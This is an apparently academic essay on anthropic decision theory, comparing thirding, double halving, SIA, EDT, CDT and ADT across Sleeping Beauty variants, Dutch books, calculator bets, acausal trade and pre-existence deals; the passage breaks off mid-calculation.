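The main alternative is generalised double halving. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, define it in terms of complete histories, from the start of the problem to the end. A double halver rules out the histories in which she never makes her present observation and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. She then divides each history's probability equally among the points where she makes that observation. The method is called double halving because Beauty gives heads 1/2 when she wakes and still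 gives it 1/2 after learning that it is Monday. Armstrong found that people tend to want this pair of answers.

A driver who is a double halver and follows EDT treats his choice at this junction as his choice at both. A plan to continue with probability p is therefore worth 4p − 3p² at the junction, as it was in the bar, so he again chooses p = 2/3.

If the driver is a double halver who follows CDT, he will depart from the best plan. Under that plan, he has a 1/3 chance of taking the first exit and a 2/3 chance of reaching both junctions, so he gives the first junction a probability of 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. Exiting is then worth 4/3 and continuing is worth 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3, so he prefers to continue for certain.

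Thirding goes with CDT because a thirder already counts repeated visits in her probabilities, so she should count only one visit when she evaluates an act. A double halver doesn't count repeated visits in her probabilities, so she needs EDT to count them when she evaluates an act.

### Why the best plan passes, and why worse ones can too

A plan passes the thirder's test if an agent who uses thirding and CDT never prefers another act to one the plan might have her take, assuming she expects to follow the plan at every other decision point. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that every plan that is best ex ante (judged by the prior) passes this test. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later described exactly which plans pass.

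The proof relies on small changes to the agent's plan. If she makes an act slightly more likely wherever she might take it, the plan's value changes at a rate equal to the thirder's value for the act times the expected number of visits. In the driver's case, let c be the probability of continuing and e the probability of exiting, so the plan is worth 4ce + c². Under his best plan, the rate of change is 4c = 8/3 for exiting and 4e + 2c = 8/3 for continuing. Both equal the thirder's value of 8/5 for each act times the 5/3 junctions he expects to visit. An agent can't improve the best plan by shifting probability from one act to another, so no alternative can look better to the thirder.

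Other plans can pass because the test detects only improvements from small changes. Suppose the first exit is worth 1, the second 0 and the motel 2. The best plan is never to exit, which gives the driver 2. But if he plans always to exit, he knows that any junction he reaches is the first. If he drove on, he would expect to leave at the second exit and get 0, so he exits and gets 1. Always exiting therefore passes. So does continuing with probability 1/4, which is the worst plan and worth only 7/8. If he uses double halving and EDT, only the best plan passes, because he compares whole plans.

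Three Awakenings has a similar trap. If Beauty can randomise, her best plan is to press Right about 15% of the time. That plan passes and is worth about $221. But she can also get stuck pressing Right every day for $100.

Double halving with EDT can also miss the best plan, because the agent reconsiders her response to only one observation at a time. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, a forgetful player chooses between Left, Centre and Right at one kind of decision, which may come up twice, and between X and Y at another. Her expected payoff is 5lrx + ry, where l, r, x and y are the probabilities with which she chooses Left, Right, X and Y. Always choosing Right and Y is worth 1, and she can't improve on it by changing her response to just one kind of decision. But choosing Left and Right with equal probability, and always choosing X, is worth 5/4.

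Choosing Centre and X is worth nothing, but it passes the thirder's test, because a player who normally chooses Centre can't get the payoff of 5 by departing from it once. It fails the test for a double halver who follows EDT. In general, every best plan passes the double halver's test, and every plan that passes the double halver's test passes the thirder's, but neither converse is true.

Conitzer identified a class of problems in which a thirder who follows CDT always gets the best result. In these "additive" games, each choice adds its own amount to the total and has no effect on later awakenings. Suppose pressing Left pays $3 at each awakening after heads, and pressing Right pays $2 at each awakening after tails. A halfer who follows CDT values Left at $1.50 and Right at $1, so she always presses Left and averages $1.50. A thirder who follows CDT values Left at $1 and Right at $1.33,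 so she always presses Right and averages $2.

Halving with EDT can fail even in an additive game if the agent treats her choice as evidence about what she does after a different observation. In another of Conitzer's examples, put here in terms of coloured rooms, Beauty is equally likely to wake once in a red room, once in a blue room, or once in each. If she wakes only once, Left pays $3. If she wakes twice, Right pays $2 each time. Always pressing Left is best, earning $2 on average, compared with $1.33 for always pressing Right. But when she wakes in the red room, she rules out the blue-only outcome and gives the other two 1/2 each. If she expects to make the same choice in both rooms, Right seems worth 1/2 × $4 = $2 and Left only $1.50, so she presses Right.

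### When the counterpart is a predictor

So far every counterpart has been the agent herself at another time, but in Newcomb's problem it is a predictor. The agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and can take both or only the opaque one. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A causal decision theorist normally takes both, since the predictor has already made his prediction.

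But the predictor may have predicted her choice by simulating her, in which case she might be the simulation. If she gives being the simulation a probability of 1/2, she should take one box even under CDT, because her expected gain from doing so is 1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines how far this approach can go.

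This approach can work even if the predictor is right only 75% of the time. The agent can imagine that the predictor tosses a coin, simulates her if it lands tails, and fills the box at random if it lands heads. This has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty, with one choice after heads and two after tails. A thirder therefore assigns a probability of 1/3 to being simulated, and values taking one box at about $332,667 more than taking both. Multiplying this by 1.5, the expected number of choices, gives $499,000, the same advantage for taking one box as when calculated before the coin toss.

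Some counterparts respond to the agent in more complicated ways. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, Dorothea faces a prisoner's dilemma with her twin, Theodora. Theodora has to choose twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if neither does, 5 if only Theodora does and 0 if only Dorothea does. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

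1/6 + 2p² − 4p³/3.

Theodora would behave this way if she simulated Dorothea three times on each occasion, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and went against it otherwise. Dorothea can therefore give a probability of 6/7 to being one of the six simulations. With that probability, her best policy, cooperating about 88% of the time, passes the thirder's test and is worth about 2.19. Two other policies also pass. Never cooperating is worth 2.08, and cooperating about 36% of the time is worth only 1.68, the least of any policy.

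Cooper and colleagues also propose a more general rule, "generalised generalised thirding", that doesn't require simulations. It weights each counterpart by how strongly its policy responds to a small change in the agent's policy. The agent's probability of being that counterpart is proportional to this weight multiplied by the expected number of times the counterpart acts. The rule also specifies how each of the agent's acts would affect what the counterpart does. They prove that if the counterparts' policies depend smoothly on the agent's, every policy that is best ex ante passes the test for an agent who combines this rule with CDT.

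With this rule, Ada could trade with Bruno and still follow CDT. Suppose he decides as she does with probability p. One way to apply the rule has her give 1/2 to being herself and 1/2 to being in Bruno's place. If she is herself, trading costs her one statue. If she is in Bruno's place, choosing to trade raises the chance that he trades from 1 − p to p, and his trading gives her three statues. Trading is better when

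1/2 × 3(2p − 1) − 1/2 × 1

is positive, which means that p must be above 2/3. This is the same threshold as under EDT. She still needs to know p before she can use it, so the rule doesn't help her find out whether she and Bruno are linked.

These probabilities are strange as beliefs. Suppose Newcomb's predictor simulates the agent twice and ignores the first result. A thirder's probability of being simulated rises from 1/2 to 2/3, but she should still take one box. Since the same response can be modelled with different numbers of simulations, the rule allows infinitely many sets of probabilities that support the same policies. If twins in a prisoner's dilemma wear different-coloured shoes, each may also have to give some probability to being the other twin, even though she can see which shoes she is wearing. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that they are looking for beliefs that justify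 good policies. DiGiovanni takes the opposite approach, in which an agent settles her beliefs first and then acts on them.

The approach requires a counterpart's policy to depend continuously on the agent's, so it can fail when, for example, a predictor reacts sharply to any randomising at all. Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable theory of self-locating belief can make CDT endorse the best policy in every problem where that dependence is discontinuous. On a reasonable theory, in their sense, an agent never thinks she might be in a situation that has no chance of arising. If an exact copy of her might exist, she also gives some probability to being the copy, and thinks that taking an act would make the copy more likely to take it. They also show that the approach can fail if counterparts don't randomise independently each time they act.

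These results would not change Lewis's mind either. Cooper and colleagues define the best policy by treating the agent's policy as evidence about her counterparts. A causal theorist who makes a plan after she is born will still plan to take both boxes if the predictor relies on her genes. An agent who cannot take seriously the idea that she might be the prediction has no reason to change her plan.

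### Where ADT and updating agree

In the coupon problem, ADT and thirding with CDT lead to the same decision at every price, although the ADT agent gives tails a probability of 1/2 and the thirder gives it 2/3. By the outsider's probabilities, a non-indexical Beauty who follows ADT expects to gain 1 − 3x/2 from a policy of buying at £x. A thirder who follows CDT values a single purchase at 2/3 − x. Multiplying this by 1.5, the expected number of awakenings, also gives 1 − 3x/2.

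| Non-indexical Beauty | Value she calculates | Pays up to |
|---|---|---|
| ADT | 1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x | £2/3 |
| Double halver, EDT | 1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x | £2/3 |
| Thirder, CDT | 2/3 × (1 − x) − 1/3 × x | £2/3 |
| Halfer, CDT | 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x | £1/2 |
| Thirder, EDT | 2/3 × 2(1 − x) − 1/3 × x | £4/5 |

The agreement extends to average utilitarians. If a thirder follows CDT and cares about the average over the copies, her own purchase after tails raises that average by only (1 − x)/2. She therefore values buying at 2/3 × (1 − x)/2 − 1/3 × x, which is positive when x is below £1/2, the same limit as under ADT.

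This works because the copies agree on how good each complete history is and the game is additive. In non-additive games, a thirder who follows CDT may settle for a plan that an ADT agent would reject. ADT agents who are exact copies compare their joint policies directly, as the driver did in the bar, so they would not get stuck pressing Right in Three Awakenings.

When copies are selfish, they don't agree on how good each history is, and the choice of probabilities can matter. A selfish thirder pays up to £2/3 for the coupon, like Armstrong's physically selfish agent, but the psychologically selfish agent pays only £1/2. The disagreement is about what a selfish woman should want in a world where somebody else exists in her place. The theorems about forgetful agents don't cover that question.

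DiGiovanni's own combination can also lead to different decisions from ADT. If he accepts SIA, an unselfish Beauty who has made no commitment should use the last row of the table. She will then buy the coupon at 75p, although on Sunday she would have expected this policy to cost her cause 12.5p on average.

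## First dispute: are the copies counted twice?

An unselfish Beauty who combines SIA with EDT will pay up to £4/5 for a coupon, although before the experiment she would have wanted her later selves to buy it only below £2/3. Critics think she gets the higher figure by double counting. Using SIA, she thinks tails is twice as likely as heads because there are twice as many awakenings after tails. Using EDT, she then counts the purchases at both of those awakenings as results of her choice.

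Suppose a world has prior probability P and contains n copies who all choose alike, and the choice gains X for each of them. Under the prior, the policy's expected value is the sum of P × n × X over all the worlds. SIA makes each world's probability proportional to P × n. An altruist who follows EDT then multiplies by n again because she expects n gains, so she ranks policies by the sum of P × n² × X. A halfer who follows CDT makes the opposite mistake by leaving n out.

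The error grows quickly with the number of copies. A total utilitarian philosopher using ADT would bet on the larger universe at odds of up to 10²⁴ to one, but with SIA and EDT he would accept odds of 10⁴⁸ to one.

### A gift at 75p

In the gift-giving version of the incubator, each woman can pay £c to have the machine give £1 to the other woman, if there is one. Suppose the women are total utilitarians. As with the coupon, the world loses c after heads and gains 2(1 − c) after tails, so by the prior they should give only if c is below 2/3. A woman who updates by SIA and follows EDT instead calculates

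2/3 × 2(1 − c) − 1/3 × c = 4/3 − 5c/3,

and gives whenever c is below 4/5. If giving costs 75p, she expects the world to gain about 8p, but the policy loses 12.5p on average.

Her 8p is a real average. If the machine runs a thousand times, about 500 women will be in worlds that lost 75p and about 1,000 in worlds that gained 50p. If each woman reports her world's gain or loss, the reports average about 8p. But the two women in each tails world report the same 50p, so the average counts it twice. Over the thousand runs, the women lose about £125 in total.

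This case involves no sure loss, because the gifts leave the women better off after tails. It shows only that an altruist who reasons this way will follow a policy that does badly when judged by the prior probabilities, and an updater may be willing to accept that.

### Losing whichever way the coin lands

In *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, Briggs (2009) built a Dutch book against a thirder who follows EDT. A bookie offers Beauty one bet on Sunday and another each time she wakes. She cares about her total winnings.

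| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +$15 | −$15 |
| Monday's bet | −$20 | +$5 |
| Tuesday's bet | None | +$5 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

Sunday's bet is fair. When Beauty wakes, she values the second bet at 1/3 × (−$20) + 2/3 × $10 = $0, where the $10 reflects her expectation that she will take the bet twice after tails. Briggs makes each bet slightly more generous than in the table, so Beauty strictly prefers to accept them all. She then loses almost $5 however the coin lands.

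The loss comes from the second bet. Under the prior probabilities, accepting it at every awakening has an expected value of 1/2 × (−$20) + 1/2 × $10 = −$5. A halfer who follows EDT makes the same calculation and refuses. A thirder who follows CDT counts only one $5 win, values the bet at −$3.33 and also refuses.

A Dutch book has to work even if the victim knows the whole scheme. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern proposed one against thirders in which the second bet pays $10 after tails, but Briggs points out that it depends on deception. If the bookie offers that bet at both awakenings, Beauty gains $5 after tails. If he offers it only on Monday and she knows this, she learns from the offer that it is Monday and refuses. In Briggs's own version, the bookie makes the same offer at every awakening, so he could take the amnesia drug himself and still carry out the plan.

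Christopher Hitchcock had already found a Dutch book against halfers who follow CDT. It reverses the signs of Sunday's bet and makes the later bet pay $10 after heads and lose $10 after tails. Such a halfer ignores the other awakening, so she values the later bet at zero and again loses $5 either way.

In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz argues that these losses don't show that the victim is irrational. On this account, a causal decision theorist does badly in such games because she is paired with another self who also follows CDT, and she could not have done better given what that self does. Someone who follows EDT can't use this defence, because she has already counted the other self's bet as a result of her own.

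Briggs's case shows that combining SIA, EDT and concern for total winnings can lead to a guaranteed loss, but it doesn't show which of the three to give up. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) describes a generalised version of Sleeping Beauty in which thirders who follow CDT also lose. This result can be combined with Briggs's to argue for being a halfer, or with Hitchcock's to argue against CDT. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) also defends halfing, and rejects CDT as unsuitable for the problem.

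### The calculator bet

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, devised a case in which the number of copies is the same in every possible world. In it, you think a mathematical statement has a 50% chance of being true. A calculator that is right 99% of the time gives the answer "true". Someone then offers you a bet in which you win $1 if the statement is true and lose $1,000 if it is false.

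If you are the only person involved, you expect to lose $9.01 on this bet at 99% confidence. But suppose the universe is so large that N copies of you are in this situation, each with a calculator that makes its own random errors. Suppose also that you follow EDT and care about the copies' total winnings.

| | Statement true | Statement false |
|---|---|---|
| Copies whose calculator says "true" | 0.99N | 0.01N |
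| Total result if they all bet | +$0.99N | −$10N |
| Prior probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability after updating | 0.99 | 0.01 |

With the updated probabilities, betting is worth 0.99 × $0.99N − 0.01 × $10N, or about +$0.88N. With the prior probabilities, it is worth 0.5 × $0.99N − 0.5 × $10N, or about −$4.5N. The updating agent would risk up to $9,801 to win $1, though a 99% reliable calculator justifies risking only $99.

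This result doesn't depend on SIA, since there are N copies whether or not the statement is true. The agent counts the calculator's answer twice, once when she forms her belief and again when she works out how many copies would have seen that answer. The deciders in Psy-Kosh's charity case face a similar problem, though no one is copied. So if double counting is a reason not to update on one's own existence, it is also a reason not to update on a calculator's answer.

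Christiano accepts this. An impartial agent who follows EDT has to add up the results for everyone whose decision is linked to hers, so he keeps the second count and drops the first. In the calculation from the prior, the two possibilities get weights of 0.5 × 0.99 and 0.5 × 0.01, a ratio of 99 to 1. The agent therefore bets exactly as an ordinary person would after updating. In Christiano's view, updating describes what happens inside the expected utility calculation, so the agent shouldn't also do it beforehand. If "belief" means the odds at which she would bet, her beliefs are a result of the calculation.

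This gets the bet right, but oddly, the agent still uses a probability of 50% for the statement after a reliable calculator has shown "true". Double halving has the same consequence. In a large enough universe, some copy's calculator shows "true" whatever the facts are, so a double halver can't rule anything out. Someone who just wants to know whether the statement is true would surely say it is 99% likely.

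Training could produce an agent that counts twice. Suppose a developer trains N identical agents and rewards each of them with the group's total winnings. In each round, the developer picks at random either the agents whose calculators said "true" or those whose calculators said "false", and lets them bet on their calculator's answer. Half the time, the developer picks the 0.99N agents whose calculators were right, and each receives a reward for betting. The rest of the time, the developer picks the 0.01N agents whose calculators were wrong, and each receives a penalty. The penalty is about ten times as large as the reward, but 99 times as many agents receive the reward, so the agents learn to take a bet that costs the group an average of about $4.5N a round.

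### Which copies are linked?

The calculator result also assumes that the agent's decision is linked only to those of the copies whose calculators agree with hers. Suppose instead that the copies who see "false" can bet on the statement being false, on the same terms, and that they decide as she does. If they all bet, 0.99N copies win $1 and 0.01N lose $1,000, for a total of −$9.01N, whether the statement is true or false. She will now refuse the bet even if she has updated.

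In *Lukas Finnveden's Shortform*, Finnveden considered a reader's broader version of this reply. A person who bets on a theorem is also deciding for similar people elsewhere who are betting on questions she knows nothing about. Since she has no evidence about their questions, she should want them to bet as the prior recommends, and so should bet that way herself. Finnveden conceded that this might be right but found it unsatisfying. The argument works only if the universe contains many such people with other bets, and the agent could still count twice when facing an important enough decision that came up everywhere. That seems a serious weakness, because an agent following a good decision theory should refuse to risk $1,000 for $1 whether or not strangers are making unrelated bets.

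### When there was a chance to commit

DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* gives Briggs's case the same answer as Psy-Kosh's. It argues that Beauty should bind herself on Sunday to accept only the first bet, but that if she had no chance to bind herself, she should take the second bet too.

She could avoid the $5 loss by binding herself in advance to refuse the later bets. Merely knowing on Sunday that she will take them doesn't help, because refusing Sunday's bet would replace a certain loss of $5 with an even chance of losing $20 or gaining $10, which is still −$5 on average. She would therefore pay almost $5 to be prevented from taking the later bets.

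His advice for a Beauty who couldn't bind herself is harder to accept here than in the incubator case. A woman the machine has just created can say that she never had the earlier point of view. Beauty had it on Sunday, when she understood the scheme and took the first bet, so she can say only that she no longer has it.

Another of Finnveden's examples suggests that commitments don't always help. An agent who cares only about one charity can give it $10 or spend the money on a ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100 for it. She can also make copies of herself in any state of mind she likes. She considers buying the ticket and, if it wins, making 1,000 copies who have the experience she is having now. Under SIA, this plan makes her chance of winning

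(1,001 × 0.01) ÷ (1,001 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.99) = 91%.

The ticket now seems to be worth $91 to the charity, but by the prior it is worth $1. Being able to commit herself doesn't protect her here, because this is the plan she wants to commit to.

She isn't counting the charity's money twice, since the charity gets $100 however many copies there are. One reader therefore blamed EDT's tendency to "manage the news", favouring acts that are good signs even if they cause nothing good. This reader said FDT would avoid the plan, and didn't find the updating agent's choice in the calculator case obviously wrong. DiGiovanni also finds such plans counterintuitive but doesn't think they raise a new kind of problem.

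### White, black and grey rooms

DiGiovanni's other main reply is that not updating can also lead to losses. The example comes from Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015). Beauty wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she has no memory of Monday. One coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. A bookie offers her one bet on Sunday and another whenever she wakes in a white or black room.

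| | Tuesday's room is grey | Tuesday's room is white or black |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +22 | −20 |
| Bets in white and black rooms | −24 | +9 and +9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. It may be Monday before a grey room, Monday before a black room, or Tuesday after a black room. Halfers and thirders agree that these are equally likely, so there is a 2/3 chance that she sees both white and black rooms. If she follows EDT and expects to choose alike in both, the bet seems to be worth 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = +4. She takes it, and would take it in a black room for the same reason. But taking the bet in both rooms is worth 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3 by the prior. If she follows CDT, she values the bet at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and refuses.

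In the white room, she counts the payoff of the bet she would make in a black room. That bet loses only if a black room is followed by a grey one, and she knows that this didn't happen. This causes the trouble, because she counts the black-room bet only when it wins.

Conitzer writes that, to a causal decision theorist who is a thirder, an agent who combines halving with EDT makes two mistakes that normally cancel out, one in her probabilities and one in counting the effects of her act too many times. In this case, the white and black rooms are similar enough to link her choices, so she still overcounts the effects. But because she can tell the rooms apart, her probabilities contain no mistake to offset the overcounting.

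Beauty could avoid the loss by denying that her white-room choice is evidence about her black-room choice. That would be hard to defend if, say, a brain scan had shown that the colour of the room plays no part in how she decides. The Dutch book still works if she is only 99% confident that she would choose the same way in both rooms. It doesn't require memory loss either. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two psychological twins who share a bank account and can't communicate. One wakes whenever there is a white room and the other whenever there is a black one, and they lose money in the same way.

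This is a good reply to anyone who thinks EDT is safe with double halving, but it doesn't work against a fully updateless agent. She still counts the world with the black and grey rooms, so she values the policy at −3 and refuses. A comment on *CDT=EDT=UDT* makes the related point that EDT with SSA can't coordinate agents who observe different things, while UDT probably can. An agent who uses SIA and EDT also loses to Conitzer's bookie, so the example seems to favour updating less.

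### Selfish givers and unselfish traders

An agent double counts only if she cares about what her copies win. In the gift example, a selfish woman who uses SIA and EDT counts only her own payment and the £1 she receives after tails. The copies affect her probabilities but don't add to her payoff, so she stops giving at 2/3, like a physically selfish woman who follows ADT.

Even a little altruism brings back some of the double counting. If she values the other woman's money half as much as her own, she will pay up to 3/4 under SIA and EDT. ADT agents will pay at most 2/3, whether they are physically selfish, total utilitarian or any mixture of the two.

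Ada and Bruno are more exposed to the double-counting objection, although each cares about only one thing. Ada wants statues wherever they are, so if there are many Adas, each cares about what all of them achieve. Suppose there are either ten Adas and one Bruno or one Ada and ten Brunos, with equal probability, and that either all of them trade or all refuse. As before, each Ada can make one statue or three gardens, and each Bruno can make one garden or three statues.

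| | Statues if all refuse | Statues if all trade |
|---|---|---|
| Ten Adas, one Bruno | 10 | 3 |
| One Ada, ten Brunos | 1 | 30 |
| Average by the prior | 5.5 | 16.5 |
| Average by an Ada's updated probabilities | 9.2 | 5.5 |

Under the prior, trading triples the expected number of statues. But an Ada who updates assigns probability 10/11 to the world with ten Adas, where trading produces fewer statues, so she refuses. The Brunos reason the same way about gardens and also refuse. SSA gives the same probabilities as SIA if the reference class contains all the Adas and Brunos, since there are eleven agents in either world.

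Selfish traders avoid this problem, but they are poor candidates for trade between universes. The incubator's machine can deliver £1 to the woman in the next room, but an agent can't deliver anything to another universe, so she can help only someone whose goals don't depend on where the goods are. Such goals also make an agent care about what her copies do.

An updating Ada could insist that she isn't making a mistake. If there are ten Adas, trading leaves them with seven fewer statues, and ten out of every eleven Adas are in that position. To persuade her to trade, one would have to show that she should still care about the average over both worlds.

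### Where an agent gets its prior

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) argues that AI and team agents should judge their choices by the effect on utility as calculated before the game began, even if they can control only the current decision. This standard makes sense for a team or a machine set up for a purpose. If the owner of a thousand identical trading programs wants the highest total profit, she should not let them count their copies twice. It is less clear why a person who finds herself in a room, with no owner and no earlier plan, should accept the same standard. Bets can't settle this, because people disagree about whether an expected loss calculated from the prior matters.

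Finnveden sympathises with EDT and thinks double updating produces "dumb and surely-avoidable accounting errors". An agent with a complete, consistent prior could avoid these errors by never changing it. But a real agent has no such prior. She has to work one out by reasoning, and learning from reasoning can cause the same errors as learning from observation.

Suppose two mathematical statements each have a 50% chance of being true, independently of each other. Half of your copies try to prove the first and half try to prove the second, and each copy succeeds if its statement is true. You prove yours, so you now think there is a 50% chance that both are true. If they are, all your copies have found proofs and will bet as you do. If not, only half of them have. If you follow EDT and count all those bets, you will therefore risk up to $2 to win $1 on a bet that both statements are true. Using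 the prior probabilities, you should risk no more than $1. This is the same problem as Conitzer's white and black rooms, with proofs in place of colours.

One reader suggested that this double counting can't happen with the beliefs an agent needs before she can use EDT, because any agents whose decisions are linked would have to share those beliefs. Finnveden thought this plausible but doubted that all linked agents would start from the same beliefs. If they don't, an agent could double count while constructing the prior that was supposed to prevent it. Nobody has yet described a way to build a prior that rules this out.

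## Second dispute: does an existing agent owe anything to a deal made before it existed?

Armstrong's model of trade excludes pre-existence deals, which are agreements that possible agents would have made before it was settled which of them would exist. The double decrease depends on this exclusion. An updateless agent has no obvious way to exclude these deals, because it chooses its policy using its prior, which includes worlds where it is never created.

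In *Acausal Trade*, Armstrong assumes that an agent has no responsibility towards a different goal it would have had if things had gone differently. He warns that dropping this assumption could change acausal trade radically. Every agent might end up maximising the same universal utility function, in which the prior determines the weight of each possible goal.

### A bet already lost

Counterfactual mugging is the standard example of being asked to pay for a benefit in a world that didn't happen. Omega, a predictor who is never wrong, tosses a fair coin, tells you that it landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after tails.

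A policy of paying is worth 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950 under the prior, and a policy of refusing is worth $0. An agent who follows UDT therefore pays, because learning that the coin landed tails doesn't reduce the weight it gives to heads. An agent who updates on tails refuses, because paying is then a certain loss of $100.

If people can bet on the coin beforehand, someone who pays can come out ahead whichever way it lands. Suppose he bets $5,050 on tails at even odds. After heads he has $10,000 − $5,050 = $4,950, and after tails $5,050 − $100 = $4,950. Whatever side bet a refuser makes, a payer can make one that leaves him $4,950 better off than her in both cases. But anyone who hears about the coin in time to bet can also commit to paying. Both sides agree that she should, but they disagree about someone who had no warning.

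*Acausal Trade* asks when an agent would profit from changing its decision theory. A causal decision theorist that expects to face Newcomb's problem would rewrite itself to take one box, but only for predictions made after the rewrite. An agent that accepts FDT's account of how decisions are linked would do it for earlier predictions too, since it can still expect to get the million. Either agent would also rewrite itself to pay in a counterfactual mugging it expected to face. But if an agent first considers the problem when Omega tells it that the coin landed tails, rewriting itself can only cost it $100. Armstrong grants that there may be arguments for paying based on symmetry or rationality, but there is none based on profit.

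Armstrong also considers a version with arithmetic in place of the coin, in which Omega asks for the $100 because 17 × 19 is 323. An agent that hasn't yet done the multiplication could commit to paying while it is still uncertain. Armstrong thinks it should clearly check the multiplication instead, but this is less clear than he suggests. If the agent gives the equation a 50% chance of being true, committing has an expected value of $4,950 at that moment. Checking first is worth nothing, because the agent will refuse to pay if the equation is true, and if it is false, Omega won't reward an agent that would have refused. Even brief uncertainty seems to be enough to make committing worthwhile, so Armstrong's argument is stronger when the agent was never uncertain.

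### Insurance sold too late

An agent is never uncertain about its own existence before it exists. In Armstrong's example, Omega tells you that you had a 50% chance of being born as someone else, with radically different values that you consider stupid. The question is whether you have any reason to serve those values.

Suppose a fair coin decided whether Ada or Bruno would exist. As in Armstrong's earlier illustration, either can raise the other's utility by y by giving up y²/2 of their own. Before the toss, the best deal for both goals would have been that whoever came to exist would give 1 to the other's goal. Ada's goal would then lose 1/2 if she existed and gain 1 if she didn't, for an expected gain of 0.25. In effect, the deal would insure each goal against its agent not existing.

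But nobody could have sold Ada this insurance, because by the time she can agree to anything, she knows that she exists, and the premium would be a pure loss. A driver who insures his car in January still owes the premium in December, even if he has had no accident, because he agreed to it when he might have had one, whereas Ada never agreed to anything. Armstrong adds that an FDT agent which hadn't accepted such a deal would never want to change its mind, since it would gain nothing. Humans are not idealised FDT agents, so he thinks they needn't accept the deal either, or build agents that do.

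He allows for exceptions, such as a large network of agents who are committed to the deal and enforce it. If real agents will trade only with those who honour the deal, and Ada expects to gain more than 1/2 from trading with them, she should pay the premium for the sake of that trade.

Another exception applies if all possible worlds are real (modal realism) and Ada cares about the worlds in which she was never born. Bruno then really exists in one of those worlds, so a deal between them is ordinary acausal trade. Armstrong sees no philosophical difference between another world and a part of our own world that we can't affect.

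The remaining exception is a case in which someone simulated Ada and Bruno before either existed, so the simulations could have negotiated. Agreeing would have benefited the simulated Ada, but never the real one. If Ada can't tell whether she is the simulation, agreeing may benefit her.

### What each deal requires

Armstrong's series describes both a pre-existence deal and the alternative he prefers. In *Acausal Trade*, agent 1 wants to raise the utility function u₁ and exists with probability q₁, agent 2 wants to raise u₂ and exists with probability q₂, and both exist with probability q₁₂. For the pre-existence deal, he imagines disembodied representatives of each utility function negotiating before the universe begins.

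The representatives could agree to maximise u₁ + u₂. But a goal would then have full weight if its agent had a one in a billion chance of existing, and presumably none if the chance were zero. Armstrong therefore has them maximise

q₁u₁ + q₂u₂.

Suppose agent 1 exists and can increase u₂ by g if it reduces u₁ by c. The deal requires it to do so as long as q₂g is greater than q₁c. Agent 1 stops when adding one more unit to u₂ would reduce u₁ by q₂/q₁ units, and agent 2 stops when adding one more unit to u₁ would reduce u₂ by q₁/q₂ units. If both agents become less likely to exist in the same proportion, these ratios don't change, so neither agent gives less and there is no double decrease.

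For agents who actually exist, Armstrong instead counts each utility only in worlds that contain its owner. They maximise

I₁u₁ + I₂u₂,

where each I is 1 if that agent exists at any point and 0 if it never does. Agent 1 then bears its costs in every world where it acts, but the benefits count only in the fraction q₁₂/q₁ of those worlds that also contain agent 2. It stops when the marginal cost reaches this fraction, which is the probability that the other agent exists given that it does.

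The table compares the deals when Ada and Bruno each exist independently with probability q. Under the pre-existence deal each gives 1, and under the deal between existing agents each gives q. The "before" columns show the expected gain for Ada's goal before anyone exists, counting every possible world. The "after" columns show the expected gain once Ada knows she exists.

| q | Pre-existence deal, before | Pre-existence deal, after | Existing agents' deal, before | Existing agents' deal, after |
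|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.4 | 0.0095 | 0.005 |

Under the pre-existence deal, an existing Ada gives up 1/2 and has a probability q of receiving 1, so her expected net gain is q − 1/2. When q is 0.1, the deal is worth about five times as much as the alternative before she exists, but once she exists it gives her an expected loss of 0.4. Nine tenths of the expected benefit to her goal comes in worlds that contain Bruno but not her.

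The loss also grows with the number of agents who might have existed. If Ada has to honour the same deal with a hundred possible counterparts, each with a 10% chance of existing, she expects to lose 40. Armstrong adds that the agents would all need the same prior, and that it isn't clear how much effort they would have to make to exclude agents whose existence is logically impossible.

Even the representatives might not all accept these terms. Suppose Ada exists with probability 0.9 and Bruno with probability 0.3, independently. Ada gives 1/3 if she exists, and Bruno gives 3 if he does, which sets his own goal back by 4.5. The expected gain to Bruno's goal is 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3 and the expected loss is 0.3 × 4.5 = 1.35, so a representative who knew that he represented gardens should refuse. Under this relation between the amount given and the loss to the giver's goal, the rarer agent's goal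 gains only if that agent is at least 71% as likely to exist as the other. The weights make more sense for someone who doesn't yet know which goal will be hers.

### Is ADT consistent here?

Armstrong's argument about insurance depends on Ada's knowing that she exists, but ADT uses the probabilities of an outsider who doesn't take her existence into account. Under ADT, her existence should therefore affect her choice even less than the coin would in counterfactual mugging, since the coin is ordinary evidence, which an ADT agent can use.

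What ADT recommends depends on how Ada values worlds without her. Suppose she and Bruno accept the linking "whichever of us exists gives y to the other's goal", and each exists with probability q, independently. If Ada values statues in every world, her expected gain by the outsider's probabilities is

q × y − q × y²/2,

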